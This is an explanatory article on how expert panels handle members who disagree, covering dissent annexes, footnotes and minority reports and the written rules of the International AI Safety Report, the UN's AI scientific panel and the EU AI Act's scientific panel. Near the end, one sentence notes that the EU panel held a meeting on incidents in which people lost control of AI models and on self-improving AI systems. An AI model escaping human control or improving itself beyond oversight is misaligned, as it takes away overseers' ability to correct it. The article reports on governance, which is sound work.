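# Dissent annexes and minority reports in AI risk advisory panels

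## What a dissent annex is and how to tell whether it works

A dissent annex is a statement at the end of an expert panel's report in which one or more members explain where they disagree with the rest of the panel. Governments and international bodies set up such panels to advise them on questions that specialists understand better than officials do, such as how much radiation is safe or whether a new AI model could help someone build a weapon. Each panel publishes one report, but its members seldom agree about everything, so it has to decide what to do with a member who still objects when the report is ready.

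Two international bodies assess the risks of AI in this way. A group of writers led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio produces the International AI Safety Report (2026), with advice from a panel of nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has forty members, published a preliminary report in July 2026. Both bodies are new, and much of the experience with expert dissent comes from older institutions. One is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose practice helped inspire the UK government's principles for Bengio's report. Another is the US National Academies, a private institution that advises the federal government on science.

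### How many drafts become one text

The National Academies' *NRC Report Development Procedures* (2016) describes how a panel writes a report. A committee of roughly 10 to 20 volunteers outlines it. Individual members often draft the chapters, the chair guides the writing, and staff help combine the drafts and make the style consistent. Outside reviewers, whose names the committee doesn't know, then comment on the draft. The committee must respond to their comments but needn't agree with them, and all the members sign off at the end. Individual members generally get no credit for a chapter, because the "author of record" is the whole committee, including any members who didn't work on the chapter or who dislike it.

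The majority text is the body and summary of such a report, which go out in the name of the whole panel or its chair, even if nobody took a vote. Control over its wording varies widely. The chair controls it in Bengio's report. Under the principles for the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), as the project was then called, the chair picks the writers and has the final say on scope, content and wording. The advisory panel comments on drafts. A secretariat collates the comments, coordinates the edits and advises the chair on making the report suitable for policy readers, which probably gives it more influence over phrasing than its name suggests. Governments wanted UN staff to have less influence over the UN panel's report, handling administration and logistics but staying out of the content, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's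 AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*.

Under the IPCC (2013) procedures, scientists write the chapters and are responsible for them, while government delegates approve the summary for policymakers line by line. The delegates should consult the lead authors to keep the summary true to the findings. But if the two texts still differ after the governments have accepted the report, the chapters change to match the summary. An author can therefore win an argument in a chapter but lose it in the summary, the part that matters most. According to *The Politics of Approval*, the summaries are the IPCC's most circulated products, and ministers' speeches and news stories repeat their sentences.

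The rule a panel uses to settle its text determines how much an objector can demand. Where the rule is consensus, one stubborn member can hold up the report, so the others have a strong reason to rewrite the disputed sentence. A vote takes that power away from the objector. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), for example, proposes that an advisory council revise the report's language by a two-thirds majority on each amendment. Some bodies use a silence procedure, adopting a text unless a member objects by a deadline. Where the chair decides, members can only try to persuade. An annex is therefore a gain for a member whom the chair could overrule anyway, but for a member who could have blocked the text, it may be what the others offer in return for letting the text through.

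The historian of science Naomi Oreskes, in CAI's *Experts Assessing Experts*, traces the rise of the idea that experts should agree on one text to the years after the Second World War, when scientists began to worry that without a single voice they would look as if they didn't know what they were talking about. Beatty (2006), in *Masking Disagreement among Experts*, found a similar concern in a group that had to set the maximum acceptable dose of radiation. Its members had to weigh the benefits of consensus against an accurate account of how far they disagreed, and worries about their credibility and authority shaped how they did so.

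### The forms an objection can take

Suppose a panel writes, "Tests before release will catch most dangerous capabilities of an AI model." One member, Ruiz, thinks this is wrong, because users keep finding capabilities that the testers missed. The chair won't change the sentence.

The chair might instead add the line "Some experts doubt that tests before release will catch most dangerous capabilities." This is reported disagreement, in which the panel's majority describes, in its own words, a dispute among experts in the field. A recorded dissent is an objection by one or more panel members, printed in the report. The two are easy to confuse because their content can be nearly the same. But a reader of the chair's line can't tell that a member of this panel, who saw the same evidence as the others, rejected the finding. Ruiz also didn't choose the words, and "doubt" is weaker than what she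 thinks. The line does have the advantage of appearing in the body of the report, where people will read it.

AI and climate panels have rules for both explaining disagreement and recording it. The UK government's principles ask the writers to set out where and why the wider expert community disagrees, and let panel members have their own differing views noted. The IPCC (2013) principles require the panel to explain differing views when consensus fails and to record them on request. Scientific differences go into the scientific document, and those over policy or procedure into the report of the meeting, which far fewer people are likely to open.

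The lightest recorded dissent is a footnoted objection, attached to the passage it disputes: "Ruiz disagrees. Users have repeatedly found dangerous capabilities that testers missed." A short noted view isn't tied to a particular passage and states a position with little argument: "Ruiz noted concern that the report puts too much trust in testing." It suits a complaint about a report as a whole. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) quotes one such complaint, made by the Irish representative in 2024, that the tone of the international AI report was "excessively negative".

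A dissent annex gives the objector several pages instead of a few lines. Ruiz could begin "I cannot support the finding on testing", go through the cases one by one, and explain why the majority's studies don't settle the matter. A minority report is a full alternative report by some of the members, with its own reasoning and usually its own recommendations. They might write, "We find that tests before release will miss many dangerous capabilities, and we recommend that developers release new models in stages." Ruiz would need time and, in practice, allies to produce one.

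Longer forms of dissent allow a fuller argument, but they tend to sit further from the sentence they dispute. Anyone who reads the disputed passage is likely to see a footnote, though a footnote has no room for evidence. An annex has that room, but readers are more likely to miss it because it is at the back of the report.

Ruiz can also act outside the report. She can refuse to sign, which leaves her name off the list without explaining why. She can resign, which may draw attention but gives up her say over the text. Or she can help to write a shadow report, which members or critics publish without the panel's authority. Scientists who write papers together usually have only the first two options. In *Minority Reports*, a philosopher's case for printing dissent in science, Dang (2023) points out that a co-author who rejects the majority's result can remove their name or leave the collaboration.

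Some panels use a blanket disclaimer. In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* (2026), the members affirm a "broad consensus" and add that nobody is expected to endorse every point. Readers learn that members may disagree, but not who disagrees or about what. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* criticizes the report for this, arguing that forty experts from different disciplines and regions are bound to disagree and that the value of an independent panel lies in letting the public see where.

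### Two hypotheses and five checks

A formal channel for dissent may preserve a disagreement by recording the objection and its reasons, so that later readers can return to it when new evidence comes in. This can be called the preservation hypothesis. A judge who dissents "is writing for the future", as the law professor Hartnett told the New Jersey State Bar Foundation (2025). The channel may also have an effect before anything is published. Dang cites the US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who found that nothing was better than an impressive dissent for making whoever is writing the majority opinion refine and clarify the draft. Similarly, a chair who knows that Ruiz will publish a dissent has a reason to recheck the claim about testing.

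The parking hypothesis predicts that the same channel will have the opposite effect. Without an annex, the chair has to persuade Ruiz, soften the sentence or risk an awkward resignation. With one, the chair can thank her, put her objection in the annex and keep the sentence. Ruiz has been heard, so she has less to complain about. Most readers stop at the summary, so the majority's framing still dominates, and the panel looks more open than before. The dissenter also starts from a weak position, having "already failed to persuade a majority", as another law professor, Thomas Healy, told the Foundation.

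Five checks can help to tell the hypotheses apart in a given case.

| Check: was the dissent... | Favours preservation | Favours parking |
|---|---|---|
| Filed? | Members with a serious objection use the channel, or the majority revises the text because they could | Members drop objections, or the majority steers them to the annex to avoid revising |
| Printed? | The report contains the objection with its reasons, in the objector's words | The report contains a line or two without the reasons |
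| Carried into summaries and press coverage? | The summary and news stories mention the objection | They give only the majority's finding |
| Answered by the majority? | The majority changes the passage or explains why it rejects the objection | The passage stands as if nobody had objected |
| Acted on? | Officials or later panels take up the objection | No later decision draws on it |

These checks aren't equally informative. Printing proves little, since both hypotheses predict it. Filing is ambiguous. From 1977 to 2013 the US National Institutes of Health convened panels on disputed medical questions and allowed them to issue minority reports. According to Dang, the panels produced more than 160 consensus reports and three minority reports. The low number of minority reports could mean that the option made majorities write careful texts that nearly everyone could accept, that members felt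 filing was unwelcome, or that the panels didn't disagree much.

Summaries, press coverage and the majority's reply are better evidence, because the hypotheses make different predictions about them. If panels print dissents in full but leave them out of the summary and never answer them, then parking is the better description. A reply counts as engagement even if it rejects the dissent, for example by explaining why the majority trusts the testing studies despite Ruiz's objection.

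Action is the hardest result to interpret, because officials may adopt the dissenter's position for reasons unrelated to the dissent. A member may also file a strategic dissent, meant to delay action or create doubt rather than to correct the report. With good publicity, such a dissent could pass every check, because the checks measure whether an objection stayed under discussion, not whether it had merit. Dang calls capture by special interests perhaps the most pressing objection to minority reports.

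### What case histories leave out

Much of the evidence on these checks comes from case histories, which are mostly about dissents that proved right. The standard example is Justice John Marshall Harlan's lone dissent in *Plessy v. Ferguson*, the 1896 Supreme Court decision that upheld racial segregation. The Court came round to Harlan's view 58 years later in *Brown v. Board of Education* (National Constitution Center, *Looking Back Famous Supreme Court Dissents*). But the legal historian Melvin Urofsky, in Literary Hub's *Just How Partisan Is the Supreme Court*, knows of no evidence that this dissent, or several others now in the canon, made any great impression on readers at the time. An observer who ran the checks in 1900 would probably have scored it as parked. Chicago-Kent College of Law quotes Urofsky as writing of Supreme Court dissents in general that "nearly all of them are forgotten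 today".

Krishnakumar (2000), in *On the Evolution of the Canonical Dissent*, counted favourable references to dissents in later Supreme Court opinions and set ten as the threshold for canonical status because the numbers fell sharply around there. Justice Louis Brandeis's dissent in *Olmstead v. United States*, a wiretapping case, had 37 citing cases, while few dissents outside the canon had more than three or four. Krishnakumar began with dissents that were already famous or vindicated, so ordinary ones are presumably cited even less.

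A dissent that proves right may not become famous, either. Soon after the Civil War, the Court struck down the law that made paper money legal tender, and Justice Samuel Miller dissented. Within a year the Court reversed itself. Its new opinion echoed Miller's argument without mentioning his dissent, an omission Krishnakumar attributes partly to embarrassment over the episode. Anyone who looked only at citations would miss the dissent's influence. Looking at all of a panel's reports, instead of only the dissents people remember, corrects for fame but not for uncredited influence like this.

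The other gap in the record comes earlier, in the drafting. There's no dissent to find if Ruiz persuades the chair to change the sentence, or if she gives up because the others are tired of her, so the channel's best and worst results look the same from outside. Sometimes the participants explain what happened. The Many Smiles Collaboration, a 21-laboratory psychology project that Dang describes, promised from the start to publish substantial dissents as supplements. Nobody needed one because the main text could describe the remaining disagreements. The organisers reported that the promise itself had made collaborators more confident about taking part.

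Panels that advise governments often disclose less. The National Academies keep all drafts and review documents confidential even after they release a report, according to their *Principles and Practices That Guide Our Work*. Outsiders have had to rely partly on leaks from insiders, which are mentioned in *Enter advisers, stage left, with facts*, a Times Higher Education review of a book on how the Academies manage their public image. The IPCC is more open. Once a report is final, it publishes the drafts that went out for review, the reviewers' comments and the authors' responses, so readers can follow an objection from the first comment to the final wording.

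## Arguments for and against printing dissent in expert reports

Arguments for printing dissent usually start from how a text changes when everyone has to agree on it. The science policy scholar Daniel Sarewitz described this in a *Nature* column, which Philosophy of Science Portal's *Consensus reports as scientific facts for government policy?* (2011) reprints in full. Sarewitz sat on a panel of 18 experts that spent more than a year on a research plan for geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. The members fought over the word "geoengineering". Sarewitz didn't mind the word but gave way to those who did, to gain bargaining power on other points. Many ideas dropped out of the report because too few members cared enough to keep them in, which is no evidence that the ideas were bad.

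Omitting dissent can deprive readers of information they need. According to Dang, the IPCC's 2007 report left out the contribution of melting polar ice sheets to sea-level rise because its scientists couldn't agree on how large it would be. Later observations were well above the report's projection. A signed dissent with a higher estimate would at least have given coastal planners a second number to consider.

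The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Why Societies Need Dissent* (2003) that people share what they alone know less often than their group needs, because the whole group benefits but only the speaker loses goodwill. A formal channel might help by making dissent a normal part of a panel member's job. It could also discourage dissent, since it puts the member's name in print next to an unpopular view.

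Sarewitz wants panels to copy the US Supreme Court, which presents dissents as forcefully as the majority's opinion, instead of putting them at the back. But the Court can safely show its divisions because a five-to-four ruling binds the parties as firmly as a unanimous one, whereas an advisory panel can only persuade. One of Sarewitz's examples can also be used to argue for either side. In 2009 a US task force issued a consensus report saying that doctors were overusing mammograms, and opponents of health-care reform seized on it. Sarewitz concludes that consensus doesn't settle disputes. That seems right, but a dissent by a cancer specialist would presumably have helped the opponents even more.

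An annex also would not have recovered most of what the geoengineering panel lost, because members who trade away a point have in effect agreed not to dissent on it, and no one writes an annex for an idea that no member strongly supports.

### Several interpretations or one

In *Keep it complex*, Stirling (2010) proposes putting expert disagreement in the main text of a report instead of an annex. Stirling, who has studied science advisory committees and sat on them, wants "plural and conditional" advice, in which experts set out several reasonable interpretations of the evidence and state the assumptions and values behind each. Stirling's best evidence is a comparison of 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of energy technologies. Many of the studies gave tiny uncertainty ranges or none, yet results across the 63 differed by many orders of magnitude. An official could have used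 them to justify almost any ranking of the technologies.

Stirling cites the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee as proof that plural advice can work. The committee sets interest rates, and its reports explain why members recommended different ones. The UK's 2003 science review of genetically modified crops also discussed divergent views openly. Stirling, who was a member, thinks this helped supporters and critics of the crops work together, because neither side had to win outright. The review's minutes also documented covert attempts to damage Stirling's career. By 2010 nobody had repeated the review's open approach to disagreement.

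The Bank's committee has an advantage over most panels because it ends each meeting by voting and setting one rate. An official who receives three interpretations from an AI panel could pick the most convenient one. Stirling replies that a single definitive account is even easier to manipulate, and that plural advice makes political pressure more visible, though not harmless.

The case for a single text is partly historical. Van der Sluijs, van Est and Riphagen (2010), who are critics of the single text, recall in *Beyond consensus* that governments set up the IPCC in 1988 amid many contradictory studies because they wanted a clear basis for international policy. The panel's first report, published in 1990, became the scientific basis for the UN climate convention of 1992. A set of competing interpretations seems unlikely to have done that so quickly. Dang also cites evidence that even modest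 scientific dissent lowers public support for environmental policy.

But this kind of authority attracts attacks. In the Netherlands, ministers answered parliamentary questions about scientific uncertainty by pointing to the IPCC, year after year. According to van der Sluijs and colleagues, opponents of climate policy learned that the best way to fight it was to attack the science. Opponents can also discredit a claim of consensus merely by finding some scientists who disagree, according to the communication researcher Kathleen Hall Jamieson, whom Hawks cites in *Consilience, convergence, and consensus*. A panel that has already printed its dissents is less exposed to this tactic.

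Van der Sluijs and colleagues found that IPCC authors reported diverging views in the chapters, as the rules required. But the summaries for policymakers did not show where those disputes were, so a minister would have had to read the entire report to find them. This is what the parking hypothesis predicts. Van der Sluijs and colleagues also concede that a report can give minority views so much prominence that readers forget what nearly all scientists accept.

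### When a panel's majorities contradict each other

Sometimes a panel has no coherent majority view to report. Suppose Ruiz and two colleagues, Adler and Novak, must decide whether a new AI model poses a serious risk. All three agree that it does if and only if the model will have a dangerous capability and the safeguards against misuse will fail. They vote as follows.

| | The capability will exist | Safeguards will fail | Serious risk |
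|---|---|---|---|
| Ruiz | yes | yes | yes |
| Adler | yes | no | no |
| Novak | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Although each member's judgments are consistent, the panel accepts both premises by two votes to one and rejects the conclusion that follows from them by the same margin. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars had already noticed it in courts, where one majority of the judges may find that a contract was valid, another that the defendant breached it, and a third that the defendant is not liable.

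The same three people, with the same opinions, would report no serious risk if the chair called a vote on the conclusion, but a serious risk if the chair called votes on the premises and derived the conclusion from the results.

List and Pettit proved that the problem goes well beyond majority voting. Suppose that a rule for combining judgments has to meet three conditions:

- It works for any set of individually consistent views.
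- It gives every member equal weight.
- It treats every proposition in the same way.

No such rule can guarantee a group position that is consistent, answers every question and includes everything that follows from what the group accepts. Panels can get around this by giving something up. If the chair decides, members no longer have equal weight. If members vote only on the premises, the panel treats some propositions differently from others, and members may not agree on which ones are the premises. If the panel requires unanimity, it may leave questions unanswered, and here it would leave all three unanswered.

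With three linked propositions, a majority rule guarantees consistency only if it requires more than two thirds of the votes, according to List and Pettit. A council of thirty, with ten members voting like Ruiz, ten like Adler and ten like Novak, would declare by 20 votes to 10 each time that the capability will exist, that safeguards will fail and that there is no serious risk. The Oxford Martin proposal for two-thirds votes on each amendment would allow that text.

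Discussion can also remove the contradiction. If Adler persuades Novak that the safeguards will hold, the three members can be ranked from most to least worried, and the majority's answers match those of Adler, who is in the middle.

Suppose, though, that nobody budges, and the panel votes on the conclusion and reports no serious risk. How much of the disagreement survives depends on what it prints:

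- **A bare vote count.** "Two to one against" reveals that someone objected, but not why. If the panel prints the count for all three questions, a careful reader can reconstruct the pattern. Only one member accepted both premises, so the remaining yes votes must come from two different people. The reader still doesn't get any names or reasons.
- **A footnote.** "Ruiz disagrees and considers the risk serious" puts a name beside the disputed finding. It also makes Ruiz look isolated, although most of the panel agrees with her on each premise. Adler and Novak reject the finding's opposite for incompatible reasons, and since both are in the majority, neither has anything to footnote.
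- **A reasoned annex.** Ruiz can explain that her colleagues each reject a different premise. A later panel could do a lot with this. If a new model shows the capability, Novak's only reason for voting no is gone, and the panel now finds a serious risk by two to one. If the safeguards fail in practice, Adler switches instead. Either discovery is enough to reverse the finding.

This is about the strongest case for preservation, but it depends on Ruiz describing her colleagues' views fairly. It would be better if they wrote for themselves, as Supreme Court justices do in concurring opinions when they agree with the result for different reasons. A panel that invites only dissents will miss such differences within its majority.

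List and Pettit consider only yes-or-no judgments, but many risk panels would rather give probabilities. Probabilities reduce the problem but don't remove it. Suppose members give a premise 90% where they would have said yes and 10% where they would have said no, and treat the two premises as independent. Ruiz then puts the risk at 81%, and Adler and Novak each put it at 9%, which averages 33%. If the panel instead averages the probabilities for each premise first, it gets about 63% for each, and multiplying them gives a risk of about 40%.

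Members may also agree on the probabilities but disagree about what counts as "serious". The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk argues that useful advice has to include some value judgments like this one, according to *Information and deliberation in the Covid-19 crisis and in the climate crisis*. The public can scrutinise these judgments properly only if expert bodies publish their dissents.

### Dissent as a bargaining threat

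Ruiz might never need to publish her annex. She could show a draft to the chair, who might add a paragraph explaining that most members accept each premise. If that satisfied her, she could withdraw the annex.

Ruiz's threat to publish a dissent works only if the chair would rather avoid an annex. If journalists and officials never read annexes, the chair can tell her to go ahead and publish. Leaving earlier dissents in unread annexes therefore weakens later threats. The chair also has to believe that Ruiz would file. If everyone knows that filing would keep her off the next panel, the chair may wait for her to back down.

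Pamuk, whom Dang quotes, expects the possibility of public dissent to be "a disciplining force" that stops committees from overstating or understating uncertainty. That may well be right, but on the geoengineering panel, the members who got their way on the title were those who treated the word as non-negotiable. The threat of dissent can help stubborn members as well as those with good evidence, and it can weaken a sound finding as easily as it can correct a bad one.

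Dang takes the rarity of minority reports at the National Institutes of Health as evidence that allowing dissent needn't lead to a lot of it. That's fair, but we would need the drafts to tell whether the members had influence or kept quiet. If threatening to dissent works, a disputed passage should move towards the objector's position before the objection disappears, whereas if members are giving in to pressure, the objection should disappear without any change to the passage. Trades complicate this, since Ruiz might drop one objection in return for a change in another chapter.

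### Strategic dissent

A member who wants to delay regulation can use the same leverage. *Climate skepticism and the manufacture of doubt* (Biddle and Leuschner, 2015) examines the attacks on the "hockey stick", a graph showing temperatures rising steeply in the twentieth century after centuries of much smaller changes. In 2003 Stephen McIntyre and Ross McKitrick, neither of them a climate scientist, claimed that bad data had produced the graph, but they had used an incorrect version of the data set. Their second paper, in 2005, wrongly discarded a warming pattern as noise. Climate scientists soon rejected both papers, but by then a US senator had used the first to oppose a climate bill. A congressman later sent long demands for documents to the scientists who made the graph. One of them, Michael Mann, had to get legal advice and lost a lot of research time.

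*Beyond consensus* lists the hockey stick controversy among the disputes that the IPCC's summaries should have shown to policymakers. Other scholars consider the same controversy a leading example of harmful dissent. A panel deciding what to print needs some way to choose between these two views.

Motive is a tempting test, but Biddle and Leuschner think it's a poor one. Scientists who want fame or money often do good work, sincere people can do bad work, and it's very hard to prove what anyone's motives are. They propose instead that dissent from a claim is harmful to knowledge if it meets all of these conditions:

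1. Wrongly rejecting the claim is likely to have severe consequences outside science.
2. The dissenting research violates established standards.
3. It avoids risks to producers at the expense of risks to the public.
4. The two kinds of risk fall largely on different people.

Research on bisphenol A, a chemical that resembles human estrogen, illustrates the second and third. About 90% of government-funded studies of low doses found a link to harmful effects, while none of the industry-funded studies did. Some of the industry studies used a strain of rat that is unusually insensitive to estrogen, although a US expert group advised choosing animals that respond to the kind of substance being tested.

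The philosophers Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann doubt that any such list can work. Their 2014 article, *Who's Afraid of Dissent?*, calls the targeting of dissent "both misguided and dangerous", and in *The Fight Against Doubt* they criticize the criteria that others have proposed. Miller's *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?* sets out their objections to Biddle and Leuschner. The third condition misses people who deny that HIV causes AIDS, or who question the safety of childhood vaccines, because they are acting against the interests of drug companies. The two sides also often disagree about whether anyone broke a standard, because they disagree about what is noise and what is a signal.

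Miller points out that the missed cases don't refute the conditions, because Biddle and Leuschner offer them as sufficient, not necessary. But the missed cases do show that the conditions are one-sided. On an AI panel, they could apply to a member with company ties who used bad methods to play down a danger, but not to a member who used equally bad methods to exaggerate one. The second condition would also be harder to apply than in toxicology, because methods for testing AI models are newer and probably less settled.

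In Miller's own version, dissent is inappropriate if it meets any of three conditions: it comes from a politically illegitimate process, spreads the risks of error unfairly, or uses unworkable standards of evidence. An example of the third is how an industry researcher tested modified corn on ladybugs. Nearly all the ladybugs in the first experiment had died after eight days, so in the next experiment the researcher stopped recording after seven days and declared the corn safe.

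Fairness is harder to judge. HIV deniers, whose view President Thabo Mbeki adopted as South African policy, blamed AIDS symptoms on the drugs that doctors gave to patients, so each side could accuse the other of putting patients at unfair risk. Miller would settle such cases by siding with the view that is more likely to rest on knowledge, but a divided panel could not agree on which view that was in the first place.

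*On epistemically detrimental dissent*, another response to Biddle and Leuschner, reduces the core of the problem to two factors, skewed science and effective public dissemination. This is more useful to a panel, because an annex directly affects dissemination by giving the objection an official platform. But a well-funded objector can publish a shadow report anyway, without the majority's reply beside it. Dang would require members to sign their dissents so that readers can look into the dissenters' interests, and accepts that minority reports may not suit every group. Signatures won't help much if special interests have already captured a panel, so most of the protection has to come from whoever appoints the members.

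Strategic dissent can also change a majority text without appearing in the report. Biddle and Leuschner cite accounts of IPCC authors who were reluctant to make strong claims for fear of attack, and say the size of this effect needs more research. If the effect is real, refusing to print bad dissents won't be enough to stop them from influencing the report.

### When the minority accepts the result

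John Beatty and Alfred Moore, in *Should We Aim for Consensus?* (2010), suggest a way for a group to keep a common position without pretending that everyone believes it. They argue that a conclusion gets its authority from the quality of the deliberation behind it, and that deliberation is better when it includes a minority the others can't easily dismiss. Unanimity is less reassuring than it looks, because pressure to agree can also produce it. The members need to agree only that a position may stand as the group's. Ruiz might write, "I still think the risk is serious. The panel considered my argument properly, and I accept this report as its position." A reader learns more from this than from her signature alone, because she had reason to complain about the process and vouched for it.

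*Political Authority and Scientific Authority* (Moore and Beatty, 2012) applies the idea of acceptance to the public as well. On the usual view, people are supposed to obey a political authority's commands and believe a scientific authority's statements. If deferring to scientists means accepting their conclusions rather than believing them, an official can act on a panel's report while privately siding with Ruiz.

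But people accept things for many reasons. Ruiz may be tired, or she may have traded her objection for a better chapter on something else, as Sarewitz did with the word "geoengineering". Her statement would carry more weight if readers could see how the majority had answered her. The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz once proposed a "science court" that would have forced an answer. As Persuasion's *What Happens When the Scientists Disagree?* describes it, rival experts would cross-examine each other in public before a panel of impartial scientists, who would rule on the disputed points and note where the two sides agreed. Nobody ever set up the court, and an ordinary panel can print Ruiz's annex without replying to it.

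## The written rules of AI panels on members who disagree

Whether Ruiz could print an annex at all depends on which AI panel she sits on, and in what role.

### A report that belongs to its chair

Under principles that the UK government published in February 2024, the chair and secretariat of Bengio's report first try to bring disagreeing members of the Expert Advisory Panel to a consensus. If the panel has met and still disagrees, the chair decides. The members then see a near-final version, and those who still disagree can choose to have their views noted "as footnotes or at an appendix".

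Ruiz wouldn't have to ask for this, because the option goes to every panel member who still disagrees, which makes filing easier than if she had to request it. But the offer comes after the chair has ruled on her objection, when there is probably little time left to rewrite the passage or answer her. The principles also don't specify who words the note, how long it can be, whether it carries her name, or who chooses between a footnote and the appendix, so the secretariat could cut four pages of argument to a single line and still comply.

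Only members of the Expert Advisory Panel, who are nominated by governments and international organisations, have this option. Canada's nominee is its chief science advisor, Mona Nemer, and Brazil's is a professor at the University of São Paulo, according to the member list for the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*. The writers and the senior advisers who guide them don't have this option, but their names are published and they get "shared credit as contributors". If Ruiz drafted the chapter on testing and the chair reversed its main finding, she would have no right to a footnote, even though a nominee who had only read the draft would have that right.

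This may be deliberate, because a government whose nominee can't block the text needs some way to distance itself from it. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) gives all members some distance from the text, with a notice that the panel "provided technical feedback only". Yet the member list also commits the nominees to sharing and promoting the findings in their own countries, so Ruiz could end up promoting a finding that she rejected in her own footnote.

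These rules may not formally cover the 2026 report. The UK government wrote them for the two versions of the first report, which came out in May 2024 and January 2025, and planned to review them before any further ones. The January version followed them, according to the UK government (2025). The change log on the page for the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) has only one later entry, from July 2025, when officials updated the list of panel members. The page still presents the rules as the procedure for the report, so the chair and the panel have probably kept using them.

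### Forty experts without a published rule

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), better known as resolution 79/325, founded the UN panel and has fairly detailed rules on who may serve. The 40 members sit in a personal capacity, no more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and they elect one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. The resolution has no rules on how members settle a text: no voting threshold, no requirement of consensus and no provision for a member who disagrees.

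Governments left the UN AI panel's rules of procedure open because they couldn't agree on a fuller set of principles, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. In the IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity, a plenary of all member states decides these rules. The UN panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs must write their own. They could therefore give members a right to a dissent annex without asking any government, but they have some reason not to, because the annexes would criticise their text.

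The panel has published little about its choice. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes the panel's mandate as documenting "international scientific consensus and disagreements". Those words don't appear in the resolution, which calls only for assessments that synthesise and analyse existing research, and they refer to disagreement in the field. Only the blanket disclaimer addresses disagreement inside the panel, describing the members' agreement as "broad, but not unilateral" (presumably meaning "unanimous"). The account of how the panel worked covers a three-day meeting and more than 60 virtual ones within three months, but not how members resolved disputes.

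In a panel of 40, a "broad consensus" could mean 39 members or 27. A week after the report came out, five researchers at Umeå University wrote in Tech Policy Press asking the panel to publish how it handles minority positions and what threshold it counts as consensus. One of them, Virginia Dignum, had sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel. The panel could still adopt a rule before its first comprehensive report, which the United Nations (2026) expects in 2027. The General Assembly may also revisit the panel's terms of reference that year.

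Governments can't add their own dissents. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the panel's findings don't go to the UN for review or approval. This makes the experts more independent, but it also leaves the panel without the formal approval stage at which other international panels collect objections.

### A proposal for footnotes by governments

Four months before the UN resolution, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) published an Oxford plan, *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, with more detailed rules on dissent than any the UN adopted. A committee of 15 to 20 independent experts would draft the annual report, and a council of 40 member states would approve it. The experts' wording would stand unless two thirds of the council, or 27 states, voted to change it. Any state could add a dissenting footnote without permission.

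The proposal compares these footnotes to treaty reservations, in which a state signs a treaty but objects to particular paragraphs. The comparison is limited because a reservation changes the state's obligations under the treaty, which gives other states a reason to take it seriously. A footnote to a scientific report changes no obligations, and under the proposal a government wouldn't have to give any evidence for it. A country with a large AI industry could easily attach "we do not accept this finding" to every unwelcome passage. However, a visible footnote does less damage than an unannounced rewrite, and the country would need 26 allies to get the passage changed.

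Morse and colleagues propose stricter rules for industry and civil society. Each would have an advisory council that could add a footnote only if all its members approved. This would prevent a single company from using the report to cast doubt on evidence against its product. It would also let any large developer veto a footnote in which a small developer objected to a passage that suited the large ones.

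The experts who write the annual report could not add footnotes. They would have to reach consensus on the text, with a norm of including "all credible positions". Ruiz's view of testing might therefore appear, but only if her colleagues considered it credible, and the report would not show that a committee member held it. Her main power would be to withhold consent, and a yearly deadline would strengthen that power. The council would decide by vote, partly to meet that deadline.

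The General Assembly created a panel of experts with no council of states above it. Without such a council, there is no right to record disagreement in a footnote.

### The European Union's scientific panel

In June 2026 the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the appointment of 60 independent experts to a panel under the EU's AI Act. The panel advises the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can also issue a "qualified alert", a formal warning that a model may pose a concrete risk at EU level, or that it meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk. An alert can lead the Commission to demand documents from the developer, evaluate the model or request measures, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026).

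The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires at least a simple majority of members to support an alert, which on a panel of 60 means 31. If only 30 members believe that a new model is dangerous, the alert fails and, unlike in a disagreement over a report, there is no document to which they could attach a dissent. The public record would not show that half the panel was alarmed. If one more member joined them, the alert would have enough support, and the other 29 would have a text to object to.

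The 30 dissenting members could try to publish a warning outside the panel. But members sign a declaration of confidentiality, and the Commission can dismiss anyone who breaks it. The warning would have to leave out whatever they had learned in confidence, which might well be the evidence that alarmed them.

A minority has one tool under the European Commission regulation. A third of the members, or 20, can authorise a request for the Commission to obtain documents from a developer. The request has to come from a rapporteur, the member appointed to lead a particular task, so 20 members can't use this tool without a rapporteur on their side. The AI Office must decide within two weeks of a complete request and give reasons if it refuses. When it decides not to act on an alert, the regulation requires it only to close the alert, so even 31 members warning of a danger may not be entitled to reasons.

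The regulation's articles on procedure don't expressly give members a right to have a dissent published. The AI Office and the Commission's Joint Research Centre, which together serve as the panel's secretariat, must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, subject to confidentiality, but this requirement doesn't cover votes or minority positions. The regulation leaves other voting rules, including those for voting "through silence procedure", to the panel's own rules of procedure. The members adopt these by simple majority, but only on a proposal from the secretariat and with its agreement. A majority that wanted to create a right to a dissent annex would therefore need the consent of the institution the panel advises.

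The panel's rules of procedure have to be public. The European Commission's page on the panel, last updated on 5 November 2026, lists the members' names, their declarations and their nomination of Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair, but it doesn't include the rules. Either the panel hasn't adopted them or the Commission hasn't posted them there. The panel has already taken up contentious subjects. On 9 October it held a special meeting on incidents in which people lost control of AI models, and on AI systems that improve themselves. Bengio, who has the final say over the International AI Safety Report, has one of the 60 votes on this panel.

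### The annex right in older EU rules

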